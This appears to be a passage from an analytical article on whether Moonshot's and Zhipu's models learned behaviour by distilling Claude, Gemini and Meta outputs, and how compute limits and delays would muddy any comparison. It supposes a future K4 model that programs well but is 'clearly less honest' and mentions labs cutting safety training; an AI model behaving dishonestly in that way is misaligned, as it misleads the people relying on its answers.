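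If Moonshot has switched to distilling Google's and Meta's models, as a source told Reuters, K4 could still be useful because it will show the effect of changing teachers. If K4 picked up faults specific to Gemini and lost habits that Moonshot's earlier models share with Claude, that would be good evidence that students' behavior follows their teachers'. If its behavior stayed the same, either Moonshot's own work is responsible or the teachers are too alike to tell apart.

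Moonshot may also lose computing power at almost the same time, because it rents much of its computing abroad and the new American rule restricts this. According to a person quoted in the Reuters report in The Business Times, the usual six months between major releases could stretch to a year or more if Moonshot loses that access entirely, and K4 might not appear until the middle of 2027. Zhipu designed GLM-5.5 with about 3 trillion parameters, four times as many as GLM-5.4, and may not release it before 2027. A company short of computing may cut back on safety training or produce a weaker model that makes more mistakes. If K4 behaves worse, the cause could therefore be less computing as well as less shared data.

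The limits also can't remove what the developers already have. The developers may have kept the millions of exchanges that Anthropic says they collected, and K3's own answers carry whatever K3 learned from Claude. Zhipu built GLM-5.4 on an existing model, so that release is hardly a test of training without distillation. AI-generated text also remains available on the web.

Delay makes the comparison even harder, because a developer that takes longer can keep working on a model until it behaves acceptably. If American companies follow the agencies' advice to alter the answers they give suspected distillers, a student model could get worse because its teacher gave bad answers rather than because it had no teacher.

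A well-behaved K4 would therefore be weak evidence that Moonshot never needed Claude. A K4 that was as good at programming as K3 but clearly less honest would be more informative, because a general shortage of computing power or data should reduce both programming ability and honesty. Moonshot could provide a much better-controlled test by publishing two versions of a small Kimi model, one with competitors' outputs in its post-training and one without, but it would first have to admit to using those outputs.
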